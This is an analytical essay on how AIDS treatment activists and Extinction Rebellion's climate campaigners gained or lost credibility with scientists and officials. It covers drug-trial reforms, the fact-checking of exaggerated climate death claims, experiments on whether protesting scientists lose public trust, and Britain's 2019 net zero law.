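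*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four ways AIDS activists became credible to scientists. They learned the technical language, and they spoke for the patients whom researchers needed as subjects. They combined ethical and methodological arguments to argue that fairer trials would also be better science. They also took sides in disputes that experts were already having. Their ability to speak for patients depended partly on protest, because officials believed that the activists negotiating with them could call out hundreds or thousands of demonstrators.

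### Access outside the trials

Under the activists' "parallel track" plan, people who could not join a drug trial would receive the drug while the trial was still running. Many researchers feared that nobody would then volunteer for a trial and risk getting a placebo. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, warned that wide access could slow trials or even halt them.

Martin Delaney, director of Project Inform, a San Francisco group that advised patients on treatments, argued at a medical meeting in 1988 that giving patients access to drugs outside trials would improve the trials. He said that people who joined a trial only because they had no other way to get a drug were cheating and dropping out, which was ruining the data. If they could get the drug elsewhere, he argued, the remaining volunteers would be more likely to follow the rules.

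Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that ran the AIDS trials, attended that meeting. In June 1989, he endorsed parallel track and said it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people into trials. He had previously shared the worry about empty trials, so this is the clearest case of activists changing an official's mind. He credited the argument about volunteers, although a public official has an obvious motive to credit an argument over a threat. The fear of empty trials turned out to be exaggerated, at least for ddI, the first drug Fauci wanted to release this way. Researchers completed a large trial of it even after the FDA approved it for sale.

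### Who could join

Broader eligibility had support inside the government before ACT UP asked for it. At the 1989 international AIDS conference in Montreal, Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda from activists she was almost afraid to approach. Many of her margin notes marked mistakes, but she also found sensible proposals and was surprised that the trials were not already following them. She took the document to a working group of government statisticians and soon invited activists to join its meetings. She later said, "What the activists wanted pretty much was what we wanted too."

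The statisticians reasoned that if chance decides who gets the drug, people who take other medicines or have unusual blood results will end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers and will not bias the comparison. David Byar of the National Cancer Institute added that doctors would eventually prescribe the drug to such people and needed to know whether those patients could tolerate it. Cancer researchers already ran trials this way. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor of medicine, had described the underlying disagreement as being between "fastidious" trials, which aim for a clean answer, and "pragmatic" ones, which resemble ordinary medical practice.

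The activists added evidence that the strict rules were failing, and pressure to change them. Eigo reported that one New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of ddI and found three who qualified. In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* used federal records to show that Black and Latino people were 42 percent of American adults with AIDS but 20 percent of trial subjects. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles calling for broader entry rules, one by Byar and other statisticians and the other by Thomas Merigan, a leading AIDS researcher at Stanford.

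The activists changed their minds too. ACT UP had wanted the FDA to declare placebo trials unethical. By 1991 Eigo accepted that a short placebo trial could sometimes be the quickest way to answer an important question.

### Measuring blood instead of deaths

A surrogate marker is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, as blood pressure does for heart disease. For AIDS, the obvious candidate was the number of helper T cells, also called CD4 cells, in a blood sample. If the FDA accepted a rise in that number as evidence that a drug worked, researchers would not have to wait for patients to die to get a trial result.

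Fauci supported this, but Ellenberg and the FDA's reviewers had doubts. Ellenberg pointed out that although a falling T-cell count showed that a patient was getting sicker, a drug that raised the count would not necessarily make the patient live longer. For example, certain heart drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats, the accepted marker, had recently been found to triple the risk of sudden death from cardiac arrest.

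In February 1991 the FDA's outside advisers considered a new analysis of the first AZT trial. Patients whose T-cell counts rose on the drug had done better than the others, although the rise explained only part of AZT's benefit. The advisers voted unanimously to accept T-cell counts as evidence for AZT and related drugs, and that July they recommended ddI by five votes to two. In April 1992 the FDA adopted "accelerated approval", which let it approve a drug based on a marker such as T-cell counts if the company ran further studies afterwards. San Francisco activists had proposed the idea, but Vice President Dan Quayle's council on deregulation also backed it, and the FDA's new commissioner, David Kessler, wanted to speed up the agency. The FDA was also losing control of the drug supply. By one estimate, as many as ten thousand people were taking homemade versions of another drug, ddC, by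 late 1991. Because of these other pressures on the FDA, activists probably deserve less credit for accelerated approval than for parallel track.

### Seats on the committees

From 1989 the activists wanted places on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the network of researchers who planned federally funded trials. Fauci was willing and told the group's head, Daniel Hoth, to prepare the researchers. Many balked, and one asked how they could have a serious scientific discussion with a patient advocate devoted to some unproven drug.

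On 21 May 1990 a thousand demonstrators came to the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, and occupied Hoth's office. Police arrested 82. Peter Staley, one of the organisers, had proposed dinner with Fauci beforehand to warn him and protect their working relationship. Fauci told the *New York Times* that he was surprised to hear "irrational" language from people he knew from meetings, but he kept dealing with them. After a year-long campaign he opened the meetings and gave 22 community representatives seats on committees. In return, he wanted the rhetoric toned down.

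Fauci had favoured the idea before the occupation, so the protest is unlikely to have persuaded him, but it probably helped him overrule the researchers. The protest is not a clear example of the contrast effect, because the same people did much of both the protesting and the negotiating.

### The Treatment Action Group

Committee seats made it harder for ACT UP to combine protest with technical work. Members had to follow arguments about drug chemistry and trial statistics, and most of ACT UP could not. Epstein borrows the terms "lay expert" for activists who could follow these arguments and "lay lay" for those who could not. The lay experts were mostly white, well-educated men, like the scientists they worked with.

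Women in ACT UP had much more trouble getting access to officials. To get a single meeting with NIH officials about the health of women with HIV, they held a sit-in at Hoth's office, wrote letters threatening another and confronted him in front of 5,000 colleagues. They eventually won a federal conference, held in December 1990. As the conference ended, three of the women met members of the Treatment and Data Committee who were on their way to a social event with the same officials. Some of the women then proposed a six-month moratorium on meetings with the government.

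Harrington could not believe that part of ACT UP did not want to use the seat the group had finally won. But the women saw the men's easy access as evidence that officials were choosing which patients to listen to. The disagreement was also about priorities. Many of the men had HIV and wanted effective drugs first, while others in the movement cared as much about health insurance, racism and the treatment of women. A similar dispute had already split ACT UP in San Francisco.

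In 1992 the core of the committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a smaller and more exclusive body. Barr found the break painful but said a participatory democracy with nine hundred people in the room could only last so long. Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves of TAG read every AIDS grant the NIH had funded and published a critique of the whole programme, which Senator Ted Kennedy used as the basis for a law strengthening the NIH's Office of AIDS Research. TAG no longer needed a mass meeting's consent, which made it more like the women's task force that Freeman had watched at the 1976 Republican convention. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, said that in her own work she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. Epstein found little or no evidence that the insiders had been co-opted in any fundamental sense, though they did come to trust controlled trials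 more.

### Concorde and the case for slower answers

In August 1989 the safety board overseeing trial 019 stopped it early. After an average of 55 weeks, 33 people on the placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on the lower dose of AZT. The following March the FDA extended its approval of AZT to anyone with HIV and fewer than 500 T cells per cubic millimetre of blood, which increased the drug's potential American market more than tenfold. Martin Hirsch, one of the researchers on the trial network's executive committee, later said that they would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld the result.

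Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France were already running a similar trial, called Concorde, and decided to continue. They assigned 877 people with HIV and no symptoms to take AZT at once, and 872 to take a placebo until symptoms appeared, and followed them for about three years on average. The results, which Epstein reports from a letter to the *Lancet* in April 1993, were a shock. The immediate group did better on one marker, their T-cell counts, but after three years 92 percent of them were alive, compared with 93 percent of the deferred group, and there was no significant difference in how many had become ill.

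Defenders of early treatment had two serious objections. The Concorde dose was twice what doctors were prescribing by 1993. And after the 019 result, the researchers had let patients with fewer than 500 T cells switch to AZT, so 282 members of the deferred group had taken it early. The researchers still counted them as deferred, which is the standard safeguard against bias but could have hidden a real benefit, just as cheating does. A longer follow-up of the 019 patients makes that explanation less likely, because it also found that early AZT delayed illness only for a time and did not help people live longer than late AZT.

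Activists were only partly to blame for the problems Concorde exposed. Trial 019 had counted cases of AIDS, not T cells, and its weakness was that it ended too soon. But Concorde did cast doubt on T-cell counts, the marker on which the FDA had approved ddI and ddC, and a second result that summer was worse for the activists' case. The FDA had approved ddC for use with AZT largely on the basis of small studies, including one with 56 patients and no control group. In a much larger trial, 42 percent of patients on AZT alone, 43 percent on ddC alone and 39 percent on both became seriously ill or died, differences that could have been due to chance. When Margaret Fischl, who had led the trial, told a conference in Berlin that some patients had benefited from the combination, Barr shouted that she had staked her career on these drugs, while he had staked his life.

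Deborah Cotton, a Harvard physician and FDA adviser, had voted against approving both ddI and ddC because she feared that approving drugs on weak early evidence would make good evidence harder to get. TAG came close to agreeing with her in September 1994, when it told the FDA's advisers that accelerated approval might be encouraging companies to produce more mediocre drugs like AZT, and that some companies were not doing the required follow-up studies. TAG wanted trials with as many as five thousand patients, along with access outside the trials for people who could not wait, but it did not ask the FDA to end accelerated approval. San Francisco groups accused TAG of thinking like scientists and forgetting the patients who needed an option immediately. TAG's members, many of whom had HIV themselves, replied that hype had misled them too often.

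The next class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, gave both sides evidence for their position. In late 1995 the FDA granted accelerated approval to the first, saquinavir, based on T-cell counts and a newer marker, the amount of virus in the blood. A few months later it gave full approval to another, ritonavir, after a trial of 1,090 people with AIDS in which 4.8 percent of those taking ritonavir died, compared with 8.4 percent of those taking a placebo. The researchers counted deaths, as the old rules required, but they also let all participants take AZT or a similar drug during the trial. Activists and government statisticians had argued together for trials that allowed other medicines.

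## Climate scientists and Extinction Rebellion

The British climate group Extinction Rebellion (XR) began with a finished summary of the science, whereas AIDS activists had to learn the statistics of drug trials before officials would argue with them about the rules. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, published a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. On 31 October about 1,500 people met in London's Parliament Square for XR's first demonstration. A year later almost 1,000 scientists had signed a declaration that the crisis justified peaceful lawbreaking, and some had joined XR partly to correct its public statements about their field.

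### What Extinction Rebellion took from the report

*Global Warming of 1.5°C*, the 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, contained little new research. It compared a world 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation with one 2°C warmer, and concluded, for example, that 70 to 90 percent of coral reefs would die at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C. It estimated that holding warming at 1.5°C would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, when people would remove as much of the gas from the air as they add.

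*The role of scientific knowledge in Extinction Rebellion's communication of climate futures* (2023), an analysis of the 207 press releases XR issued in 2019, found that XR cited the report as a direct justification for its founding. XR demanded that the government "tell the truth" by declaring an emergency, reach net zero by 2025, and follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly. In April 2019 its members blocked main streets and bridges in London. About 30,000 people joined a second round of protests in October, and police arrested more than 1,800. XR was therefore a radical flank in both its tactics and its demands.

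XR's 2025 date was 25 years earlier than the IPCC's estimate for the whole world, though a rich country might reasonably be expected to move faster. Lorraine Whitmarsh, an environmental psychologist who directs a British research centre on climate and society, said the date was much earlier than most scientists thought possible or necessary, according to Kalaugher (2019), in *Climate scientist or climate activist*. Scott Archer-Nicholls, an atmospheric chemist at Cambridge who had joined XR, also doubted the date, but he thought the demand was useful because it moved the debate towards cuts that might be large enough. He was in effect recommending the contrast effect as a strategy.

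Archer-Nicholls had more trouble with the slogan that there were "12 years to save the climate", which activists had taken from the 2030 figure. He pointed out that warming before 2030 would be much the same whether or not emissions fell, and that the world would not suddenly end that year. The IPCC had used 2030 as a point on a path of falling emissions, but campaigners had turned it into the date of a disaster.

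The press releases treat science as the supreme authority on what governments should do. The sociologist Simone Rödder, in Climate Matters' *Telling the Truth, Uniting Behind the Science*, contrasts this with the environmental movements of the 1970s and 1980s, which challenged official expertise on nuclear energy. Rödder credits the IPCC with the change. Individual scientists work in narrow specialisms, hedge, and seldom answer the questions that governments ask. The panel combines their results, relates them to policy and announces what the field agrees on, which makes its reports unusually easy for campaigners to use. But no report can settle who should give up what by 2025, and a group that answers such questions with "listen to the science" attributes to scientists choices they have not made.

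### Six billion deaths

On 17 August 2019 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of XR, warned on BBC World News (2019) of the "slaughter, death and starvation" of six billion people this century and said, "That's what the science predicts."

Extinction Rebellion later said in its *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (2020) that Hallam's number referred to a *Guardian* interview with Johan Rockström, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The newspaper had quoted Rockström as saying that it was difficult to see how a world 4°C warmer could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". After Hallam's broadcast, Rockström asked for a correction. The journalist had misheard "eight" as "a", and Rockström had said eight billion people "or maybe even half of that".

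The size of Hallam's number was therefore the *Guardian*'s mistake, which Hallam could not have known about, but the rest of the claim was his own. He left out that Rockström was describing a world at 4°C. He also presented Rockström's comment as a forecast of deaths, when it was a personal judgement, given in an interview, about how many people the planet could support. Nobody had published a forecast of deaths that came near six billion.

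Within a week of Roger Hallam's prediction of mass starvation, the fact-checking site Science Feedback had asked four climate and agricultural researchers about it. In *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*, Amber Kerr, who studied farming at the University of California, Davis, considered a bad case in which staple crop yields fall by 10 to 20 percent amid inequality, political instability and rapid population growth. Even then, Kerr found it hard to see how deaths would exceed tens of millions or, at most, the low hundreds of millions. Patrick Brown of San Jose State University explained how people misread such projections. A projected 10 percent fall in yield usually means 10 percent less per hectare than farmers would have grown without climate change, which may still be more than they grow today. Farmers can also plant more land. Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution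 for Science knew of no good published analysis that found any substantial likelihood of starvation on the scale Hallam predicted.

Peter Kalmus, a data scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, partly dissented. Kalmus agreed that science did not predict six billion deaths, but argued that models had tended to underestimate the melting of ice sheets, that nobody could model the collapse of a civilisation, and that climate change might help start a nuclear war. Kalmus did not see how anyone could confidently rule out the figure, and declined to rate the claim true or false. This is a fair point about worst cases, but it does not support Hallam's actual claim, which was about what science predicts.

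On 9 October the BBC's Andrew Neil pressed Zion Lights, an XR spokesperson, on the claim that billions would die. A blogger in the University of Bath's *Testing XR's claims* thought Neil had won the exchange. A few weeks earlier, Lights had told *Physics World* that getting the facts right was imperative but "a work in progress". By September 2020 Lights had left XR, was working for a pro-nuclear lobby group and was using the figure of six billion deaths against XR. XR responded with a statement attacking the lobby group's record on climate science. In it, XR conceded that people had "understandably" questioned the number, but argued that one billion deaths would be as horrifying as six, and that serious scientists were warning of catastrophe. XR had to amend the statement because the first version listed the science writer Mark Lynas among climate deniers and delayers.

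XR's better answer was a long guide to the science, written by its own scientists. The statement called it "vigorously peer reviewed". XR's *Credits and Reviewers* lists 14 reviewers, including the University College London climatologist Mark Maslin. Six of them belonged to XR's scientists' group, as did all four writers. This review was weaker than a journal's, in which an editor picks the referees, but most of the reviewers had no declared tie to the group, and the guide was checked far more than Hallam's claim ever was.

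Hallam kept making claims of the same kind. In 2023, according to Mark Lynas (2023), he said that a billion deaths were "effectively locked in" whatever anyone did about emissions. By 2026 he had co-founded a campaign called 4 Billion Dead, named after a figure that he attributed to the British insurance sector. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), David Armstrong McKay, a geographer at the University of Sussex, traced the figure to the appendix of a report by members of the University of Exeter and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for people who price financial risks. The report proposes that governments track climate risk on a dashboard, and the appendix includes a sample. Its row for "extreme" risk pairs 3°C of warming by 2050 with more than four billion deaths. The report labels the numbers illustrative and "not a prediction", and a co-author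 confirmed to Armstrong McKay that they were not based on any analysis of deaths.

As in 2019, a cautious body had published a number with conditions attached, newspapers had reported it carelessly, and Hallam repeated it without the conditions while still attributing it to that body. In Armstrong McKay's summary of the research, climate change will contribute to about 250,000 deaths a year in the coming decades, the toll will worsen with further warming, and nobody can exclude far worse outcomes.

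### The scientists who joined

XR's exaggerations kept some scientists away. Reading about its "alarmist misinformation" had put Archer-Nicholls off, and at the April 2019 protests he noticed that few other scientists had come. But he also saw people with good reason to worry, and he expected the movement to keep growing whether or not scientists took part. He thought it had shifted the debate more in two weeks than any official discussion had in his ten years as a researcher. He began advising XR on the science on its website, and said its spokespeople took his criticisms seriously.

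By December 2018, Simon Lewis, who studies global change at University College London, had already signed a letter in the *Guardian* supporting Extinction Rebellion, along with 99 other academics, authors, politicians and campaigners. He went on to attend the group's protests and blockades.

On 12 October 2019, Emily Grossman, a science broadcaster with a doctorate in molecular biology, read out a declaration in front of London's Science Museum. Yeager reported in *Hundreds of Scientists Declare Support for Extinction Rebellion* that almost 1,000 scientists had signed it. They held that governments' inaction now justified "peaceful and non-violent protest and direct action", even outside the law. The declaration endorsed this tactic but did not commit signatories to Extinction Rebellion's demand for net zero by 2025, so scientists who thought that demand impossible could still sign. The total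 does not show how many signatories studied the climate, which was not Grossman's field.

Grossman and Archer-Nicholls were among the founders of Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a British network of about 400 natural and social scientists. A sister organisation, Scientist Rebellion, works in more than 30 countries and has generally been bolder. Its members have leaked an IPCC report, blocked private jets and thrown red paint at the Spanish parliament. Kalmus, who had declined to call Hallam's figure false, became one of its best-known members. *Narratives of hope and concern* recounts that police arrested him in 2022 after he chained himself to a JPMorgan bank in Los Angeles to protest the company's fossil-fuel investments. Euronews' *From the lab to the streets* reported that the group listed dozens of scientists on trial, many of them in Germany.

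Their own profession did not always welcome them. At the annual meeting of the American Geophysical Union, a society of earth scientists, Kalmus and the climate scientist Rose Abramoff took the stage during a plenary session and unrolled a banner that read "Out of the lab & into the streets". Staff pulled it away. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that had fought the Atomic Energy Commission over reactor cooling, defended them in *Confronting the Climate Crisis with Scientist Activism* and warned that disproportionate punishment would deter others. In Times Higher Education's *Does climate activism help or hinder an academic career?* (2023), some academics said they had lost promotions or that students had reported them. Others listed their protests in grant applications as a product of their research.

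### Two years among the lab coats

*Scientists as activists* (Finnerty, 2026) is the closest account of how scientists become protesters. Finnerty, a psychologist at Lancaster University, joined Scientists for Extinction Rebellion in 2021 and describes two years of meetings, training sessions and demonstrations, with formal fieldwork from March 2022 to April 2023.

Most members did not begin by risking arrest. They worried about their careers, the law, and whether they were the right kind of scientist. Many joined through events that required little commitment, such as the Big One, a police-approved march and demonstration in April 2023. In Parliament Square that weekend, the group ran an "Ask a Scientist" stall, which was similar to the public lectures that academics already give. One member had told friends about the group for some time, but the friends joined only after seeing scientists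 act together.

Those who went further usually said they had tried everything else. They had published papers, briefed officials and talked to journalists, but policy had barely changed. They also got used to risk quickly. Finnerty found it daring to sit in the road near Trafalgar Square, but a day later, on a blocked bridge at Vauxhall, a police warning felt almost like a formality.

On 13 April 2022 the group protested at the government's business and energy department. In the planning meetings, members had argued over how to compress climate science into a few words and settled on "New Oil and Gas = Death". Someone praised Scientist Rebellion's paint-throwing but thought it might not fit the image of a scientist. So they wore white coats printed with the slogan, pasted peer-reviewed papers to the windows and glued their hands to the glass beside them. Police arrested eight or nine people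 (Finnerty gives both numbers). The protest drew more press and social media attention than larger XR blockades at Shell's headquarters at the same time.

The lab coats made a few dozen people visible in a crowd of thousands, showed onlookers that the protesters knew the subject, and helped newcomers feel they belonged. For a while the coats also seemed to protect people from arrest. In October 2019, scientists in lab coats sat in the road hoping to be arrested, but police carried them to the side. This apparent protection ended in November 2021, when police made the first mass arrest of scientists at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

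Passers-by also expected anyone in a white coat to have expertise outside their own field. At the Big One, Finnerty, a social psychologist, picked up a placard about the loss of ancient woodland, and a live-streamer asked for an expert view on woodland conservation, which Finnerty could not give. The group responded by having members check one another's placards and say what their own specialism was. People still asked whether they were "real" scientists, and the *Daily Mail* captioned them "activists in lab coats".

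Some scientists stayed away or limited their involvement. Several sociologists and anthropologists said the lab coat had discouraged them from joining, since they had never worn one, and a meeting of more than a hundred social scientists failed to agree on an alternative. When Finnerty worried aloud that the coat exaggerated the authority of laboratory science, another member answered that it was "scientism for good". Others disliked what activists wanted from them. One member said campaigners asked for the most hard-hitting fact or the best slogan, and scientists were reluctant to supply either. Some who felt this conflict left, while others kept protesting but stopped presenting themselves as scientists. Finnerty chose to film the action at the business department and avoid arrest.

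Finnerty's study provides rich evidence about scientists' motives but thin evidence about their influence. Finnerty acknowledges being a member and sympathising with the cause, and people who stay in a group are easier to study from inside it than people who leave or never join. Finnerty also did not measure whether the coats and papers persuaded anybody.

### Whether scientists should protest

Climate scientists were already arguing about this in public by the time of the declaration. Caldeira held that scientists "should not at all be advocates for change" in their professional role, because their job is to produce useful information. As a citizen, he found XR's willingness to make sacrifices inspiring. But he was bothered by the idea of getting people to do the right thing by making them believe something false. He counted XR's name as an example, since he did not think that climate change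 threatened human extinction.

Kevin Anderson, a professor of energy and climate change at Manchester, argued that scientists could not be neutral, because those who kept quiet were supporting the status quo, "a deeply political position". Over almost a decade, many colleagues had told him in private that they were deeply pessimistic about emissions, then sounded encouraging in public. In his view, XR's language was closer to the science than many experts' statements, and its protests were helping younger researchers say openly what they already believed. If he is right, XR drew on what scientists had said and also changed what they were willing to say.

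Charlie Gardner of the University of Kent and Claire Wordley of Cambridge went furthest, calling on scientists in a September 2019 paper to join civil disobedience movements. Gardner later reviewed XR's science guide, and after the 2022 protest at the business department he co-wrote an article explaining why scientists had glued themselves to it. Lewis took a middle position, saying that scientists could campaign so long as they analysed their data with scrupulous honesty and made clear when they were speaking as citizens. Rowena Diamond, a doctoral student at Cardiff who was thinking of joining XR, thought the big protests raised awareness but did not expect them to change policy.

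Part of this quarrel is about what a scientist's job is, which no experiment can settle. But Caldeira's side also has a practical argument that researchers can test. The political scientist Roger Pielke and the climate researcher Ulf Büntgen have both warned that scientists who take up causes endanger the trust that makes people listen to them.

### What protest does to a scientist's credibility

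The largest test, *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), was a registered report. The journal reviewed the predictions and methods before the researchers collected any data, so they could not quietly change a prediction that failed. They recruited Americans online in October 2024 and kept 2,856 after removing those who did not finish, gave incoherent answers or failed an attention check.

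Each participant read one of six newspaper-style articles about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. For each type of protest, one article described only ordinary citizens taking part, one had an environmental scientist called Dr Alex Fraser endorse the protest without joining it, and one had Fraser take part. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, their support for expanding offshore drilling in the United States, their support for the activists, how radical the protest was, and how much they trusted environmental scientists. Those who had read about Fraser also rated their trust in Fraser. Finally, all participants chose how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a climate charity.

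Dablander and colleagues had made nine predictions. They scored each with a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They counted a factor above 10 as strong evidence and one below 3 as weak.

| Prediction | Outcome | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Marching or breaking the law makes no difference to views on drilling | Held | 8 in favour |
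| Readers support marchers more than lawbreakers | Held | More than a trillion in favour |
| Readers see lawbreaking as more radical | Held | More than a trillion in favour |
| The more involved the scientist, the less support for drilling | Failed | 44 against |
| The more involved the scientist, the more support for the activists | Failed | 4 against |
| The more involved the scientist, the less radical a march seems | Failed | 38 against |
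| The more involved the scientist, the less radical lawbreaking seems | Failed | 2 against |
| Joining rather than endorsing makes no difference to trust in Fraser | Held | 2 in favour |
| The scientist's involvement makes no difference to trust in environmental scientists | Held | 38 in favour |

None of the four benefits that scientists hoped to bring to the movement appeared. A scientist's support for the protest did not lead readers to oppose drilling, like the activists more or give more money. If anything, it made the protest look slightly more radical. Readers' responses depended far more on their party than on anything in the article. Democrats were the most favourable to the activists and Republicans the least, but protesting did not lower Republicans' opinion of a scientist any more than it lowered Democrats'.

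The materials may explain some of the null results. All the articles, including the one without Fraser, quoted what "scientists say" about warming, so a protesting scientist added little. Only about 29 percent of the people who read about Fraser mentioned a scientist when asked to describe the article. Also, 53 percent of the sample already opposed more drilling, which left fewer people to persuade.

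Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, object that the study did not include a scientist who stayed out of the protest, so it cannot show whether Fraser would have been more trusted after saying nothing. The objection is sound for trust in Fraser but weaker for trust in environmental scientists as a whole, because participants who had not read about any scientist also answered that question, and their answers were about the same as everyone else's.

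Thürmer and colleagues showed 491 Americans the profiles of two climate scientists, an activist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians, and a researcher who gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants judged the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In a second experiment, with 636 people and predictions registered in advance, the activist had engaged in civil disobedience and the other scientist only taught and did research. Participants again judged the activist less competent and more hypocritical, and this time they also trusted the activist's whole field less.

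These effects are small. The effect in the first experiment was about 0.15 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. The design also made the effects easier to detect, because each person saw an activist and a non-activist side by side, whereas Dablander's participants read about one protest, as newspaper readers do. In the first experiment, the activist's profile mentioned rallies but also said that the scientist's research was closely aligned with personal politics and that the scientist saw no strong divide between the two. Readers may have rated the activist lower because of that statement rather than the rallies, in which case Lewis's advice to keep the roles apart might reduce the effect. Thürmer and colleagues did not test a scientist who protests but insists on the separation.

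Other studies have had mixed results. An experiment with American college students found that a scientist's arrest raised their worry about climate change and did not reduce the scientist's credibility, but the students leaned left and already supported environmental action. A survey taken before and after the March for Science in 2017 found that liberals' attitudes to scientists improved and conservatives' worsened. Together, the experiments suggest that a scientist who joins a protest loses little or no standing with the general public and wins the protest little or no extra support. Hopes like Gardner's and fears like Büntgen's both seem exaggerated.

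All of this evidence is about the public. A scientist's technical advice mostly reaches policy through ministers, civil servants and advisory committees, and none of these experiments tested how such people would treat an adviser who had glued themselves to a government building.

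## What British policymakers did after the climate protests

British ministers had been moving towards a net zero law for more than two years before Extinction Rebellion existed. The protests of April 2019 changed how Parliament talked about the climate, and they probably helped the law pass quickly. But the target date came from the government's advisers and was 25 years later than the one Extinction Rebellion wanted. The protests also gave ministers a reason to pass two laws against disruptive protest.

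### Before the blockades

The Climate Change Act 2008 committed Britain to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. It also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts that recommends targets and reports on progress. The government must respond to the Committee's advice but can reject it.

In March 2016 the energy minister Andrea Leadsom said the government expected to put a net zero goal into law, and in a 2017 strategy the government promised to do so "at an appropriate point in the future". On 17 April 2018 Claire Perry, by then the energy minister, announced that she would ask the Committee what the Paris climate agreement meant for Britain's long-term targets. *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions* (Evans, 2018) reports that the prime minister's office and the Treasury had resisted including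 the request in her speech, and that the official press release left it out.

Perry waited for the IPCC to publish its 1.5°C report and wrote to the Committee a week later, on 15 October 2018. Her letter, published by her department, BEIS (2018), asked for a net zero date and for advice on "whether now is the right time" to set one. She wrote that the Committee had recommended the request earlier that year. Zemo's *Energy Minister asks CCC whether UK should have 'net zero' CO2 target* (2018) noted that business groups were already calling for net zero by 2050. XR held its first demonstration 16 days after the letter, so it cannot have prompted the request.

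The letter also put the existing carbon budgets, the legal limits on emissions for each five-year period, "out of scope". Parliament had already set these budgets up to 2032. The Committee could therefore propose a new final target, but not the steep cuts in the 2020s that XR wanted most.

### Eleven weeks in 2019

XR's April blockades in London lasted 11 days, according to e-mc2.gr's *Extinction Rebellion may have gone quiet*. On 23 April, during the blockades, Ed Miliband, the Labour politician who had steered the 2008 Act through Parliament, put an urgent question to Perry in the Commons. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg watched from the gallery. Miliband said people could disagree about XR's tactics, but the demonstrators were right that politics had failed. He asked Perry to press for a declaration of a climate emergency, answer the Committee's advice before the summer recess, launch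 a large green jobs programme, and take up XR's idea of citizen deliberation.

Perry gave a friendly but evasive reply, transcribed in Streetguide's *Climate Action and Extinction Rebellion* (2019). She was excited that climate change was "finally moving from niche to mainstream", but worried that the protesters' message made people fearful and ignored the progress Britain had made. She did not know what declaring an emergency would entail. She also said the Committee had previously been unable to recommend net zero because it did not think the technology existed or the cost was acceptable.

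A week later Michael Gove, the environment secretary, met XR's representatives. He offered a commitment to net zero without a date and said he was open to a more ambitious target, edie reported. Clare Farrell, one of the activists, called the meeting "less shit than I thought it would be, but only mildly."

On 1 May Labour asked the Commons to declare "an environment and climate emergency". Its leader, Jeremy Corbyn, told MPs that groups such as XR were "forcing the politicians in this building to listen". Gove agreed that the situation was an emergency but did not support Labour's demand to declare one, according to RNZ's *UK Parliament declares climate change emergency* (2019). The motion passed without a vote. Theresa May, the prime minister, had reportedly told Conservative MPs not to oppose it, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Bipartisan UK Parliament declares a climate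 emergency*.

The motion is the best evidence of XR's influence in this sequence, because it met one of the group's demands within days and its sponsor, Corbyn, gave the protests as a reason. But he did so in a public speech, and a politician courting young voters has an obvious motive to praise the protests. Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019) also records him saying in the debate that his colleague Sue Hayman had challenged the government a month earlier, before the blockades, to declare an emergency. Many councils had already declared one, and the motion cited the IPCC and did not oblige the government to do anything.

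Obsant (2019) reported that the Committee published its advice the next day and recommended net zero by 2050. Theresa May announced the target in the second week of June, and it became law before the end of the month.

Protest may have sped up this last stage, which took less than two months from advice to law. A year earlier, the Treasury and the prime minister's office had not even wanted Perry to announce that she would ask for the advice. But other factors could also explain the speed. No government had ever rejected the Committee's advice on the level of a carbon budget. Britain was bidding to host the United Nations climate talks and wanted to look like a leader. May had also announced her resignation in late May, and she might have wanted to be remembered for the law.

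### Three demands and what became of them

| Extinction Rebellion's demand | What happened |
|---|---|
| The government should tell the truth by declaring an emergency | The Commons declared one in a motion with no legal force |
| Net zero by 2025 | A legal target of net zero by 2050 |
| The government should follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly | In 2020 parliamentary committees sponsored an assembly that could only make recommendations |

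The difference between a 2025 and a 2050 target is larger than it looks because warming depends on total carbon dioxide emissions. A country that cuts its emissions in a straight line from 2019 to zero in 2025 emits about three more years' worth at the 2019 rate. If it takes until 2050, it emits about fifteen and a half years' worth, or roughly five times as much. XR told Gove at a second meeting that the 2050 target was "wholly inadequate", according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Extinction Rebellion Follow-up Meeting with Michael Gove and Nadhim Zahawi*.

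The IPCC's date for the whole world was 2050, and business groups had asked for the same date before XR was founded. There is no sign in the ministers' speeches or letters that they chose it because XR's demand for 2025 made it look moderate.

The protesters more clearly gained access to policymakers. Besides the two meetings with Gove, XR's co-founder Gail Bradbrook gave evidence on the new target to a Commons committee on 18 June 2019 (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2019). She sat beside witnesses from the conservation group WWF and the Environmental Defense Fund, so MPs heard radicals and moderates together.

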